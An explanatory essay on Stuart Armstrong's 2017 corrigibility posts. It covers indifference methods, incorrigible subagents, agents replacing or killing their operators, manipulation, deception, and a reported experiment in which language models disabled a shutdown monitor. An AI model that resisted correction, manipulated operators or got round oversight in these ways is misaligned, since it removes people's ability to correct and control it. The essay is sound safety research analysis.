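# Stuart Armstrong's "Corrigibility thoughts" posts on correctable AI, manipulation and deception

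## Corrigibility, indifference methods and the three posts

A corrigible AI system cooperates when its operators, the people entitled to correct it, try to alter it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced corrigibility as a technical problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They granted that anyone who found a bug in an AI system of the day could stop the system and rewrite it, but they worried about later systems capable enough to interfere.

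Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote the paper with three co-authors. In January 2017 he published three short posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, on the difficulty of specifying exactly what a corrigible system must do. He assumes that readers know the 2015 paper and a family of techniques called indifference.

### Why an agent resists correction

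The argument starts from an idealised agent with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The agent picks the action that makes this number highest on average. Suppose it maximises a function U, but its operators meant to give it a different function, U*, and now want to make the change. If the agent keeps maximising U, it expects outcomes that score, say, 100 under U. If the operators switch it to U*, it will pursue other things, and the outcomes will score perhaps 10 under U. The agent compares these futures using U, because that is the function it has when it makes the comparison. Blocking the change therefore gains it 90, so any way of blocking it that lowers the score by less than 90 is worthwhile to the agent.

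Words such as "motive" and "incentive" mean only that some action has a higher expected utility than the alternatives, so the argument doesn't depend on a survival instinct. Telling the agent that its operators intended U* all along doesn't help, because U places no value on their intentions. If anything, it makes matters worse, because the agent then knows that a correction is coming. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent could pursue U* while the operators can correct it, then go back to U once they no longer can.

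They put this forward as a default, true of almost all utility functions. The 2015 paper is a search for exceptions.

### Four requirements, and why penalties do not meet them

Soares and colleagues ask at least four things of a corrigible agent. Armstrong's posts refer to them by number:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its operators' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its operators.
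3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells its operators about the breakage.
4. It preserves its operators' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any subagent it creates, meaning any other agent that it builds or delegates to, must be corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues reject the obvious way to get all this, which is to add penalties to the utility function for deceiving an operator, blocking the shutdown button, or building a subagent without one. An agent that maximises U and expects its operators to install U* still gains if they come to believe that U was what they wanted. A penalty doesn't remove that gain and only reduces the utility of some ways of getting it. The agent therefore has a reason to look for exotic ways of changing the operators' beliefs that fall outside the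 programmers' definition of "deception".

Soares and colleagues think programmers have already made a mistake if they build a machine that looks for ways to harm them, even if its search seems bound to fail. They compare the machine to a toaster that burns the bread, which shouldn't be fixed by adding a refrigerating element to counter the heating coil. They want a design in which the motive to deceive never arises.

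How much this proves depends on how well the agent searches. The paper judges penalties generally unsatisfactory but offers no theorem against them, and it says the problem appears only in agents with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider such options. Still, searches do find solutions their designers never imagined. In a 2002 experiment that the paper cites, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, and one of the resulting designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

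Armstrong included the same objection, that adding restrictions encourages an AI to hack them, in a list of stock replies to safety proposals. The list appears in *New(ish) AI control ideas*, an index of his posts that he began in 2015. A reader replied there that researchers dismiss too many proposals this way, and that an imperfect measure, such as limiting an AI's sensors and actuators, might still gain a good deal of time. That seems fair as a point about reducing risk, but it doesn't answer the claim that restrictions give an AI a motive to hack them, which is the claim that leads to indifference methods.

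### Paying the agent the right amount to shut down

Soares and colleagues tested the alternative on a crude form of correction, a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts, the operators either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. A normal utility function scores the result unless the operators pressed the button, in which case the agent receives a fixed reward for shutting down.

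Whether the agent tries to persuade its operators not to shut it down depends on the size of its reward for shutting down. In a made-up example, normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50 percent chance that the operators press the shutdown button. The agent can cut that chance to 10 percent by persuading them not to press it, but this reduces the value of the work to 9. If the agent gets no reward for shutting down, leaving the operators alone is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and persuading them is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it persuades them.

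If the payment rises to 20, the agent no longer benefits from that trick, but it does benefit from the opposite one. Spending 1 to raise the chance of a press to 90 percent is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, against 15 for leaving the operators alone. This is no safer, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do something alarming so that a human will press it.

A compensatory reward of 10 equals the value of normal work, so the agent is indifferent to the button. Both tricks then leave it worse off, with totals of 9.1 and 9.9 against the 10 it gets without them. A reward of 8 would also have deterred these two tricks, but the margin shrinks as the agent loses less by manipulating, and only a reward of 10 leaves nothing to gain when that loss is close to zero.

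Armstrong had been working on indifference for some years. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) found a similar conflict in agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent's current values give it a reason to interfere with what it will learn next. He presented an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem.

### The wristband robot

An indifference method changes an agent's rewards so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a chosen event, such as its own correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) collects several of these methods and applies them to a single example.

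A concert venue sells alcohol, and the law forbids selling it to anyone under 18. A robot at the entrance has three options with each attendee: give a wristband that reads "18 and over", refuse to give one, or ask for ID and give the wristband only to an adult. Half the attendees are adults. The robot can see whether a person looks old enough, and appearance is a correct guide two times in three. If the robot decides without asking for ID, there is a 1 percent chance that a human will check the attendee afterwards and correct any mistake. Later the same robot works at the bar.

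The AI's rewards look sensible. It loses 1 for each mistake that a human catches and 1 each time it bothers someone for ID. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

Each half works well alone. With only the penalties at the door, the robot gives wristbands to the people who look old enough and never asks for ID. With only the reward at the bar, it serves exactly those who have wristbands. With both, it gives everyone a wristband.

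An attendee who looks under 18 has a one in three chance of being an adult. If the robot gives them a wristband anyway, the chance that it is wrong and a human catches the mistake is 2/3 × 1/100, or about 0.7 percent. In the other 99.3 percent of cases, it sells a drink and collects its point. The nearly certain sale therefore outweighs the small fine for a bad wristband.

The trouble is that the robot's reward at the bar depends on an event, "this person has a wristband", which the robot itself controls. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such an event riggable. An event is unriggable if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does. Formally, let I_X be 1 in a complete history where the event X happens and 0 in one where it doesn't, with values in between for uncertain cases. Write I_X^π(h) for the expected value of I_X, given the history h so far and a policy π, which is a rule for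 choosing actions. Then X is unriggable if I_X^π(h) = I_X^π′(h) for every history h and every pair of policies π and π′. The wristband fails badly. For the young-looking attendee its probability is 298 in 300 if the robot gives one and 1 in 300 if it refuses. (The 2017 posts use the word "unbiased" for this condition, and there is a stronger one, "uninfluenceable".)

One remedy is to tie the reward at the bar to a different event that the robot cannot rig. Armstrong and O'Rourke pick a default policy, here "always check ID", and ask whether this person would have had a wristband under it. The policy only defines the question, and the robot never has to follow it. Following it would be a poor choice, since its expected reward is −1 because of the ID check. Since an ID check always gives the right answer, the question comes down to whether the person is an adult, which the robot cannot change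 by handing out a wristband.

At the bar, serving a drink now earns the probability that the customer is an adult minus the probability that the customer is not. For someone who looks under 18 that is 1/3 − 2/3, a loss, so the robot does not serve. For someone who looks old enough it is a gain of 1/3. The expected totals for the young-looking attendee follow from the venue's figures, on the assumption that the robot then makes the better choice at the bar:

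| Robot's action at the door | Bar reward depends on the actual wristband | Bar reward depends on the default policy |
|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 0.987 | −0.007 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for ID | −0.667 | −0.667 |

Under the new reward, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it judges more likely than not to be adults. It still misjudges some people's ages from their appearance, but these mistakes no longer increase its reward.

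Armstrong and O'Rourke see two advantages in indifference methods. The programmer can adjust a complicated reward without understanding all of it, and the result doesn't depend on the agent being weaker than its controllers, because an agent that gains nothing from rigging an event has no reason to rig it, however skilled it is. They do assume that the agent's model of the world is accurate.

The default policy makes the reward depend on what would have happened in a hypothetical case. This drawback matters more for correction than for wristbands, because operators who press a button want the actual press to count. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge this and offer what they call a causal counterfactual for that purpose. It ties the reward to two substitute events, one standing in for the real event and one for its absence. Both are unriggable, and the agent is meant to be unable to tell them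 apart from what they stand in for. At the venue, the bar reward would count only for attendees whom the human happens to check. The robot would get plus 1 for a drink served to an adult and minus 1 for a drink served to a minor. It can't influence whom the human checks, so an undeserved wristband again earns it nothing.

### The three posts

Indifference was thus the best-developed answer to the problem of motive when Armstrong wrote his posts, but he knew that an indifferent agent has no reason to make its subagents corrigible. *Corrigibility thoughts I* starts from that failure and deals with requirement 4. Armstrong concludes that a corrigible agent must give at least a little weight, from the beginning, to every utility function its operators might later install, unless one accepts that offering the agent more options can make the expected outcome worse.

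In *Corrigibility thoughts II*, Armstrong (2017) discusses requirements 1 and 3, which he regards as nearly the same because both require the agent to keep the correction mechanism working while it acts. He supposes that the problems of manipulation and subagents are already solved, and finds that the agent can still replace the operator with a fake if nobody has formally defined the operator.

The third post covers Requirement 2 and is the only one of the three about defining manipulation. Armstrong thinks manipulation may have a simple definition, but that deception is a much harder problem.

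Armstrong seems to have published the three posts as a set. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists them all on 18 January 2017, at 15:39, 15:52 and 15:57 UTC. Copies went to the Agent Foundations forum, a site for technical work on AI alignment, on 2 June 2017, along with several dozen of his other posts. They are working notes, and the longest is a three-minute read by the site's estimate. They drew little attention at the time, and the second and third have three points each from readers' votes.

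Armstrong links to the same warning in all three posts. In the first, he says that some of the results are formal but that "the boundaries of the model are very unclear". In the second, he says that a semi-formal definition of an operator might be good enough, and in the third he says the same of deception. So when he writes that corrigibility is "vulnerable" without a formal definition of the operator, he is describing a weakness in the setups he had considered, and leaving open that something less than a full definition could fix it.

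## Why a correctable agent must care about goals it does not yet have

Requirement 4 asks a corrigible agent to build only corrigible subagents. To apply it, a programmer must be able to tell when the agent has built one. In *Corrigibility thoughts I*, Armstrong argues that this is tricky and perhaps impossible.

Armstrong imagines an AI that maximises paperclips and whose operators may later turn it into a staple maximiser. The AI has an income and can buy a large stake in either General Paperclips or Staples United. He assumes that the best way to promote either product is to take over the company that makes it.

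The AI could invest the money itself, buying General Paperclips shares either on terms that rule out any further trade or with the right to sell them later and buy Staples United shares instead. It could also leave the investing to a subagent, either a pure paperclip maximiser or a corrigible agent that the operators can switch to staples.

Locking the shares has the same result as using the pure paperclip subagent, since the money stays in paperclips whatever the operators decide. Keeping the right to sell has the same result as using the corrigible subagent. Armstrong says that in most toy models one can replace a set of options with a choice of subagents, and vice versa.

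A ban on incorrigible subagents therefore achieves little by itself, because the AI can get the same result by locking its shares. Requirement 4 has to cover every choice that affects what the AI can do after a correction. The two options have the same outcome only in a simple model, though. A real subagent could do things that locked shares can't, such as resisting operators who try to dismantle it, which is a reason to watch subagents closely as well.

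### Four options

Armstrong calls the locked investment option A and the flexible one option B. Option C gives the AI slightly more of General Paperclips but destroys Staples United and most of the rest of the world. Option D does nearly the same damage and leaves the AI free to switch to staples afterwards. He scores each option by a paperclip function U_p and a staple function U_s:

| Option | U_p if not corrected | U_s if not corrected | U_p if corrected | U_s if corrected |
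|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 101 | −1,000,000 | 101 | −1,000,000 |
| D | 101 | −1,000,000 | 0 | −999,000 |

The operators will almost certainly make the change, so they will very probably end up with a staple maximiser, which under C or D will have almost nothing left to work with.

An agent with the compensatory reward described earlier takes C or D anyway. Soares and colleagues proved that, until it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, such an agent acts exactly as if nobody will. It therefore considers only the first column of numbers and chooses 101 over 100.

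The compensation causes this. If the operators correct the agent, it receives its U_s score plus compensation equal to its expected score without a correction minus its expected score with one. Under B the compensation is 100 − 100 = 0, and the total is 100. Under D the compensation is 101 + 999,000 = 999,101, which cancels the agent's whole loss from the disaster and brings the total to 101. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia entry on the method, credits this argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein and draws the moral "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

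The general theorem is that the agent accepts any gain under its normal function, however small, in exchange for any loss under the other function, however large. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

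An ordinary maximiser never does worse by its own function when it gets another option, because it can ignore the new one. But an extra option can lead the indifferent agent to do worse by the function it will end up with. Offered only A and B, it is tied between them and may well pick B. Offered C as well, it picks C, which is worse than B by that later function. Armstrong concludes that anyone who finds this unacceptable must make the agent give staples some weight from the beginning, and in all its choices, because its decisions about subagents aren't a separate category.

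One could try to avoid this by rewarding flexibility, since B keeps options open and A and C don't. Armstrong added option D to rule out this fix. D's two possible outcomes are 1,000 apart on the staple scale, while B's are 100 apart, so an agent that values a wide range of outcomes picks D. Rewarding the number of open options doesn't help either, because B and D have two each, and the agent then picks D because it yields more paperclips.

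### How much care is enough

Armstrong doesn't say how much "a bit" is. The calculations from here on use his numbers but are not in his post. Suppose the agent maximises U_p + w × U_s, where w is the weight it gives to staples. Option A is worth 100 and option C is worth 101 − 1,000,000w, so the agent prefers A once w exceeds one in a million. The same weight makes B better than D.

That very small amount of care rules out the catastrophe but doesn't make the agent corrigible. With w = 0.01, option B is worth 100 if nobody corrects the agent and only 0.01 × 100 = 1 if somebody does, so the agent gains up to 99 by blocking the correction. It may not need to block it, because option A is worth 100 either way. For any w below 1, an agent that expects a correction locks its shares in paperclips before the operators can act.

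Adding the compensatory payment to this weighted agent removes its reason to block the correction. But it then values A and B at 100 each, so even a slight extra disadvantage to staying flexible makes it prefer A. Armstrong claims only that some care about goals the agent does not yet have is necessary for it to prefer B, and his numbers support that, but something else has to make the agent want to remain correctable.

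### Causal indifference

Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) had analysed one candidate, causal indifference, a few months earlier. Under causal indifference, the agent plans as if a correction happens with a fixed probability q that the agent cannot influence. An option's score is (1 − q) times its U_p if no correction happens, plus q times its U_s if one does.

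Option B then scores 100 whatever q is. Option A scores 100(1 − q), so B scores higher whenever q is above zero. Option D scores 101(1 − q) − 999,000q, so B scores higher once q exceeds about one in a million. The threshold for C is almost the same. At q = 1/2, A scores 50, B scores 100, and C and D each score roughly −500,000. Blocking the button gains the agent nothing, because its calculations use the same q whatever it does to the button.

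This agent also has a reason to prepare for both outcomes, so Taylor expects it to gather resources before the possible button press and put off important decisions until afterwards. Soares and colleagues left open how much an agent should sacrifice to stay correctable, and the choice of q bears on this question. They saw that "at all costs" is a bad answer, since the agent might spend huge resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. Here the agent gives up one unit of U_p whenever this saves more than (1 − q)/q units of U_s, so as q approaches zero, it goes back to ignoring staples.

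Causal indifference requires the agent to imagine an outside intervention on the button. Arbital describes a cruder rule that also fixes the probability of a press at 25 percent, but evaluates each branch using ordinary evidence. Suppose an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth, and an agent following the cruder rule decides to press the button if and only if it hits. In the branch where nobody has pressed the button, the asteroid must have missed. The agent gives that branch a weight of 75 percent, so it acts as if its decision had made the Earth safer. Causal indifference avoids this error because an outside intervention on the button carries no information about the asteroid.

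Taylor simulates the intervention with a hidden mechanism that very rarely jams the button and equally rarely presses it. The agent cares only about the worlds in which the mechanism acts, where it makes no difference how hard anyone pushes the button. But it therefore ignores nearly everything that will actually happen, which leads to Taylor's two problems.

One problem is that the agent makes bad bets, because it acts as if the operators' intention to press the button did not affect whether the button gets pressed. With q = 1/2, it would bet at slightly better than even odds that the button will stay up, even when an operator is reaching for it.

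The other, more serious problem is that in some worlds the agent cares about, the operators push the button, find it jammed and turn to other means, such as bombs. That would hurt the agent's original goal. The agent therefore leaves the button alone but has a reason to stop the operators from using those other means, for instance by manipulating them psychologically. Taylor considers telling the operators not to use bombs, but calls this brittle and unrealistic.

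Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compared several such methods in a single formal model. They found that causal indifference discourages incorrigible subagents. Their proof for ordinary indifference has to assume that the agent can still obey a shutdown request whatever it did earlier. Their proof for causal indifference only has to assume that some obedient policy exists, because the agent has its own reason to preserve its ability to obey.

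Causal indifference removes the agent's incentive to change the human's request, but it gives the agent no reason to protect that request or keep the human properly informed. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person is equally likely to want the system shut down or left running, and asks for what they want unless the system manipulates them. Manipulation adds a little to the system's normal reward and sometimes stops the person from asking for a shutdown they want. The causally indifferent agent manipulates the person and then obeys whatever request it gets. The person's expected utility is −1/4, no better than if the system had shut down.

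### Which goals the agent must care about

Causal indifference fits Armstrong's conclusion, since the agent gives U_s a weight of q from the start. In his summary, Armstrong goes further and says that the AI must care about "every possible utility at least a bit". The example doesn't support this broader claim for goals the operators will never install.

Let p be the real chance that the operators switch the agent to staples, and score each outcome by the function the agent ends up with. Option B is worth 100 and option C is worth 101 − 1,000,101p. If p is below about one in a million, C is the better choice, and an agent that ignores staples makes no mistake. But if there is no limit on how bad the options can be, Armstrong's argument covers every correction that has some real chance of happening, because for any p above zero, some possible option is destructive enough to make ignoring staples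 a mistake.

His phrase would also cause trouble if taken literally, because the possible utility functions include the exact opposite of U_s, and an agent that gave both the same weight would in effect care about neither. The weights have to be proportional to the probabilities, and then "a bit" may be far too little. If the operators are 99.99 percent likely to switch to staples, the odds are 9,999 to 1, and the agent should weight staples about 10,000 times as heavily as paperclips when it makes an irreversible choice. An agent with w = 0.01 would destroy 99 units of staple value to gain one unit of paperclip value.

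Someone points out in the comments that caring a bit about U_s can also mean having a small probability of caring about it a lot. The next comment adds that even a small probability of caring a bit can be enough. For example, a one in 1,000 chance of a weight of 0.01 gives an expected weight of 0.00001, which is ten times what the agent needs to reject C.

This reading suggests another route to corrigibility, in which the agent is unsure which goal is right and treats a correction as evidence. Such an agent would favour option B, because it could learn the answer and then act on it. Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on this. In their example, programmers tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist being turned off to stop it drugging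 people. It is uncertain only about the questions its programmers thought to leave open, and their mistake lies in how they told it to find the answers. Similarly, an AI unsure whether its operators want paperclips or staples has no reason to accept a switch to thumbtacks if it gives thumbtacks a probability of zero.

The best-known version of this route is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to serve a person whose values it must infer. Carey and Everitt note that it meets all four requirements in some toy problems. It can fail when the person is not fully rational or when the AI starts with the wrong assumptions.

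In one example, a person wants one of three things and reports which. The AI believes that manipulating the person will shift the report by one place, which it can easily undo, and it expects to earn slightly more than 2/3 by doing so. If manipulation in fact leaves this person's report unchanged, the AI corrects for a shift that never happened, and the expected result is about −2/3. Leaving the person alone and following the report would have earned 2/3 whether or not the AI's belief about manipulation was correct.

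### Accepting corrections without caring about the new goal

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2026, first released October 2025) takes a different approach that needs neither uncertainty nor any weight on future goals. Each time the agent acts, it can refuse any update to its goal without penalty. Its reward for an action is the total it predicts it would earn under its original goal if it took that action and refused updates. It gets this reward whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus if it accepts. It considers only the immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect later rewards.

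If an action is worth 100 with updates refused, and disabling the update channel first would reduce that to 99, the agent leaves the channel alone and then accepts updates for the bonus. Hudson tested a version of this with three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, with a monitor that would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73 percent of the time on average. Instructions describing the transformed goal cut this to 1 percent.

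The basic method doesn't stop the agent from building incorrigible agents, so Hudson extends it to let the agent also refuse updates to every agent descended from it. Its reward is again calculated as if it does refuse them. A corrigible subagent is then as useful to it as an incorrigible one. A penalty for creating incorrigible agents, larger than any possible gain from doing so, covers cases where the corrigible kind takes more resources to build.

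The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson suggests that in the short term, training a neural network on an incorrigible goal could stand in for the list. But any such list can miss actions like buying the locked shares in Armstrong's example. The penalty stops the AI from hiring a pure paperclip maximiser but not from buying the shares, because buying them creates no agent. In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, an informal account of the same work, Hudson doubts that anyone can find a comprehensive definition of an agent, but hopes that training will teach AI systems to recognise agents anyway.

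The transformation also doesn't change the agent's preference for C and D. If the agent refused updates, A and B would be worth 100 paperclips and C and D would be worth 101, so it destroys Staples United and then accepts the switch to staples. Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do serious damage before anyone asks for an update. The informal account lists incorrigible subagents with nuclear war and engineered pathogens as harms that a corrigible AI might cause, and that separate work on cautious and reversible action may handle better.

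## Who counts as the operator, and what counts as manipulation or deception

Hudson constructs corrigible goals that allow changes "requested through designated channels". Designers usually define correction this way, by specifying a channel but not a person. In the second post, Armstrong asks what happens if the AI changes who is at the other end of the channel.

### The robot operator

Designs for a correctable AI usually define the correction event narrowly. It may be a physical event, such as a button press or a charge in the wire behind the button, or a digital one, such as the arrival of a specific encoded signal. The AI's goal includes this event but not the operator. The programmers leave the rest to the physical setup. For example, they might put the button in a room with an operator who watches the AI and wants to press the button in the right circumstances.

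Even if neither the AI nor its subagents manipulate the operator, the AI can replace the operator with something else, such as a robot or just a second wire. If the robot presses the button exactly when the operator would have, the AI has no preference between the two. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's formalism, an event with value 1 in every history where the button is pressed has that value no matter who presses it.

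Having no preference between the operator and a robot replacement doesn't give the AI a reason to build the robot, so Armstrong considers what might make it prefer one. Three things count against replacement: it may take resources, the operator may have private information that the AI wants and a robot would lack, and the AI may have a rough motive not to harm humans that happens to protect the operator in this case.

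None of these is dependable. The cost only matters if it exceeds the gain. The private information can become a reason to replace the operator. Armstrong notes that having a robot read it from the operator's brain may be much more effective than waiting for the operator's behaviour to reveal it. A motive not to harm humans might not rule out a second wire, which could make the button useless without hurting the operator.

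An AI that wants to preserve the machinery of correction, as it should under requirement 3, has another motive to replace its operator with a robot, because humans are mortal. Wanting to preserve the machinery doesn't protect its human part unless someone has defined that part. When a reader asked Armstrong what was wrong with a proposal to make an AI want to maintain its own shutdown circuitry, he replied that the AI would have a motive to kill the human to prevent any tampering with the circuitry, and could then get an automatic device to press the button.

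Armstrong doesn't estimate how often such motives would outweigh the frictions. He argues that the operator's position depends on physical facts about the world, which the AI can change.

### A coin flip in place of a decision

Armstrong's remaining motive applies to agents whose correction is unriggable, meaning no policy changes the correction's expected result. He writes that such an agent may want a robot "with the same expected outcome, but different variance". He gives no example in the post, so the one that follows is not his.

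An operator will decide tomorrow whether an agent should make paperclips or staples, and the two are equally likely. The agent has to prepare today. Preparing for one product is worth 10 if the operator chooses that product and 0 if not, so its expected value is 5. Neutral preparation is worth 6 either way, so the agent prepares neutrally.

Now suppose the agent can build a robot that flips a fair coin today and presses the button accordingly, and that nobody can reverse the result. The agent looks at the coin, prepares for the right product and gets 10. The odds are still 50/50, so the correction is still unriggable, but the agent would give up as much as 4 to have the robot. The robot increases the variance because the agent can prepare after the coin flip, when its probability for paperclips is either 0 or 1, whereas if it waits for the operator, that probability is still one half when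 it prepares.

The operator gets nothing from this improvement, because the coin matches the choice they would have made only half the time:

| What the agent does today | Expected value by the goal the agent ends up with | Expected value by the operator's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares for one product and waits | 5 | 5 |
| Prepares neutrally and waits | 6 | 6 |
| Builds the robot and prepares to match the coin | 10 | 5 |

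A stronger condition excludes the coin. In an uninfluenceable process, the result depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions do not alter, so the agent can discover the result but cannot produce it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, state this formally. Let R be a goal, h a complete history and μ a possible environment, meaning one way the world might respond to the agent. The process is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that, for every R and h,

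P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The history appears on the right-hand side only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent cannot expect its own evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction.

The paper's proof that the converse can fail uses a child who asks either parent which career to follow, and the same argument applies to the coin. In one possible environment, the operator would choose paperclips and the coin would land on staples. If the agent waits and the operator chooses paperclips, paperclips become certain, so P(paperclips | μ) must be 1 in every environment where the operator would choose them, including this one. If the agent flips the coin instead and gets staples, staples become certain, so P(staples | μ) must also be 1 here. They cannot both be 1, so no fixed assignment exists and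 the process is influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained a simulated agent on a small grid, where it could collect money as a banker or a stethoscope as a doctor. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracted 0.1. The agent could ask which career to pursue from its father, one square away, or its mother, two squares away. Each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, and the researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct one. The agent learned to ask the father because he was closer. This earned an average of 5.2 when scored by the father's answer, but only 2.45 when scored by the mother's. A second agent, rewarded only according to the answer the mother would give, earned 5.0.

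The loss can be even worse. In the paper's chess example, a coin flip determines whether an agent plays white and wants white to win, or plays black and wants black to win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping sides. Each goal keeps its probability of one half, so this too is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because it is much easier to lose a game on purpose than to win one.

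### How far the stronger condition helps

The same paper proves that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent, but the distinction still matters because the equivalent may use a different set of possible environments. Armstrong's *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) illustrates this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child decides to ask. The child hears each answer with the same probability as before, but both parents would now give the same answer, the ghost's opinion.

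In the coin example, the ghost would have to control both the operator's hand and how the coin lands. Flipping the coin early would then be a legitimate way to learn the right goal. But the agent behaves the same way in the world without a ghost, where the coin carries no information about what the operator wants, so the theorem gives the operator no reassurance.

Armstrong's 2021 post also argues that unriggable but influenceable processes are rare and unstable. If the agent finds the operator's diary and learns that the operator is 70 percent likely to choose paperclips, a fair coin no longer gives the same odds as the operator. The agent can then change the odds by choosing whether the coin or the operator decides, so the correction has become riggable.

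So the motive in the second post applies to a narrow case, but agents outside that case can behave worse. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the payoff by 1 whichever career is right. An agent with the payoffs above still asks the mother, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1, even though asking the father would have been better for both a banker and a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a choice certain to be worse by every goal it might learn.

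They propose a general repair and illustrate it with an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour, the agent can write the reward itself. If they tell it to maximise what someone would have written had nobody turned the agent on, writing in the envelope gains it nothing. In the coin example, the agent's goal becomes the product the operator would have chosen if the agent had never been active, so the robot is of no use to it.

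This has the same drawback for corrigibility as the wristband robot's default policy, since pressing the actual button may change nothing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process humans can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", and that the alternative requires rigorous decisions in advance. Operators want a correctable AI because they expect to get some of those decisions wrong.

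The repair also needs a definition of the operator. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, another of Armstrong's posts, describes an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm its goal or pick a goal at random. The process is uninfluenceable if only the human's confirmation counts, but not if the random choice counts too, so the designer must write a rule that distinguishes the two. The 2020 paper acknowledges that someone would have to define "asking" and "parent" in its own example, and leaves this for others to solve.

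### Ways to pin down the operator

Armstrong ends the second post with three possible remedies. One is to define the operator properly, which he calls "a very tricky challenge". Another is to secure the operator physically and cognitively, so that the AI can't remove them or tamper with their mind. The last is to hope that the AI learns early on not to harm them.

Armstrong doesn't develop any of these options. Securing the operator works only while the safeguards are stronger than the AI, a limit that indifference methods were meant to avoid. Hoping that the AI learns not to harm the operator relies on much the same rough motive he had already called imperfect.

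A commenter, The_Jaded_One, suggested that programmers give the AI an abstract notion of one agent creating another, then tell it that its operator is the agent that created it. The commenter thought this notion quite robust for a system able to reason about it, and expected an AI that cared about its creator from the start to avoid whole classes of paperclip-maximising behaviour.

The proposal has an advantage over a button. Who created the AI is a fact about the past, so a robot built later cannot become the creator, however well it imitates one. In the 2020 paper's terms, the creator's identity is uninfluenceable. However, the AI could still tamper with the creator's future decisions.

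Armstrong replied only that "a physical event" seems much easier to define than "an operator" or "a subagent". He had explained the difficulty in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015). He argued that without a definition of an agent, programmers cannot easily close loopholes such as an alien agent on an asteroid that will optimise the solar system if and only if it detects no subagent on Earth. Defining "creator" also requires a definition of an agent. It would also have to settle ordinary questions, such as whether a company's product was created by its engineers, its directors or an earlier AI that did most of the work, and whether a buyer ever becomes the operator.

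Another commenter wanted to avoid an explicit definition. The AI could defer to whatever controls its input channel, just as a sail moves a boat with the wind although nobody has precisely defined or measured the wind. The objection was that anything able to control the operator, including the AI, would then become the operator. The commenter answered that an AI doing what its present operator wants won't take over, because the operator doesn't want that. The reply was that as soon as the AI can subvert its controller, it is in effect already in control of itself, and the human's wishes stop counting even though the AI's goal hasn't changed. Someone else added that the operator's spouse and the director of the film the operator watched yesterday also influence the input channel.

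This disagreement is about whether an AI that is able to take control already has it. If so, the AI's deference ends once it becomes capable enough, which is when the operator most needs that deference. Otherwise, deference can last as long as the operator wants.

### Manipulation as aiming at an outcome

Since the operator is so hard to define, Armstrong asks in the third post whether requirement 2, which forbids manipulation and deception, can do without a definition. He thinks it can for manipulation. He treats manipulation as a way for the AI to get outcomes it prefers, so programmers can specify outcomes that the AI may not aim at.

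For example, an AI that cannot aim at keeping the button up has no reason to flatter or threaten the operator, or to hide bad news, in order to prevent a press. It has no reason to cut the wire either, and Armstrong notes that his approach also blocks such direct methods. The programmers don't have to define flattery or specify whom the AI might flatter. They only have to define the button's position, which is how indifference methods already treat correction.

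Armstrong claims only that this stops "certain types" of manipulation. An AI that cannot aim at keeping the button up may still influence the operator in order to get a larger budget, if the budget is not on the list.

### Why deception needs a model of the listener

The same approach doesn't work for deception, because whether a statement misleads depends on who hears it, while the button's position is the same for everyone. To Armstrong, it seems impossible to define communication that makes a listener's beliefs more accurate without properly defining the listener, especially one as biased as a human.

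Programmers also can't simply require true statements, because a lie can improve the beliefs of a listener with limited powers of reasoning. For example, suppose a homeowner always halves the risks that other people report. If an AI reports the real chance of a flood, 20 percent, the homeowner believes it is 10 percent. If the AI reports 40 percent, the homeowner correctly believes it is 20 percent. The 40 percent report would badly mislead a neighbour who takes figures at face value. It also gives the homeowner a new false belief, that the AI's own estimate is 40 percent. A rule that scores the accuracy of the listener's beliefs therefore has to specify which beliefs count.

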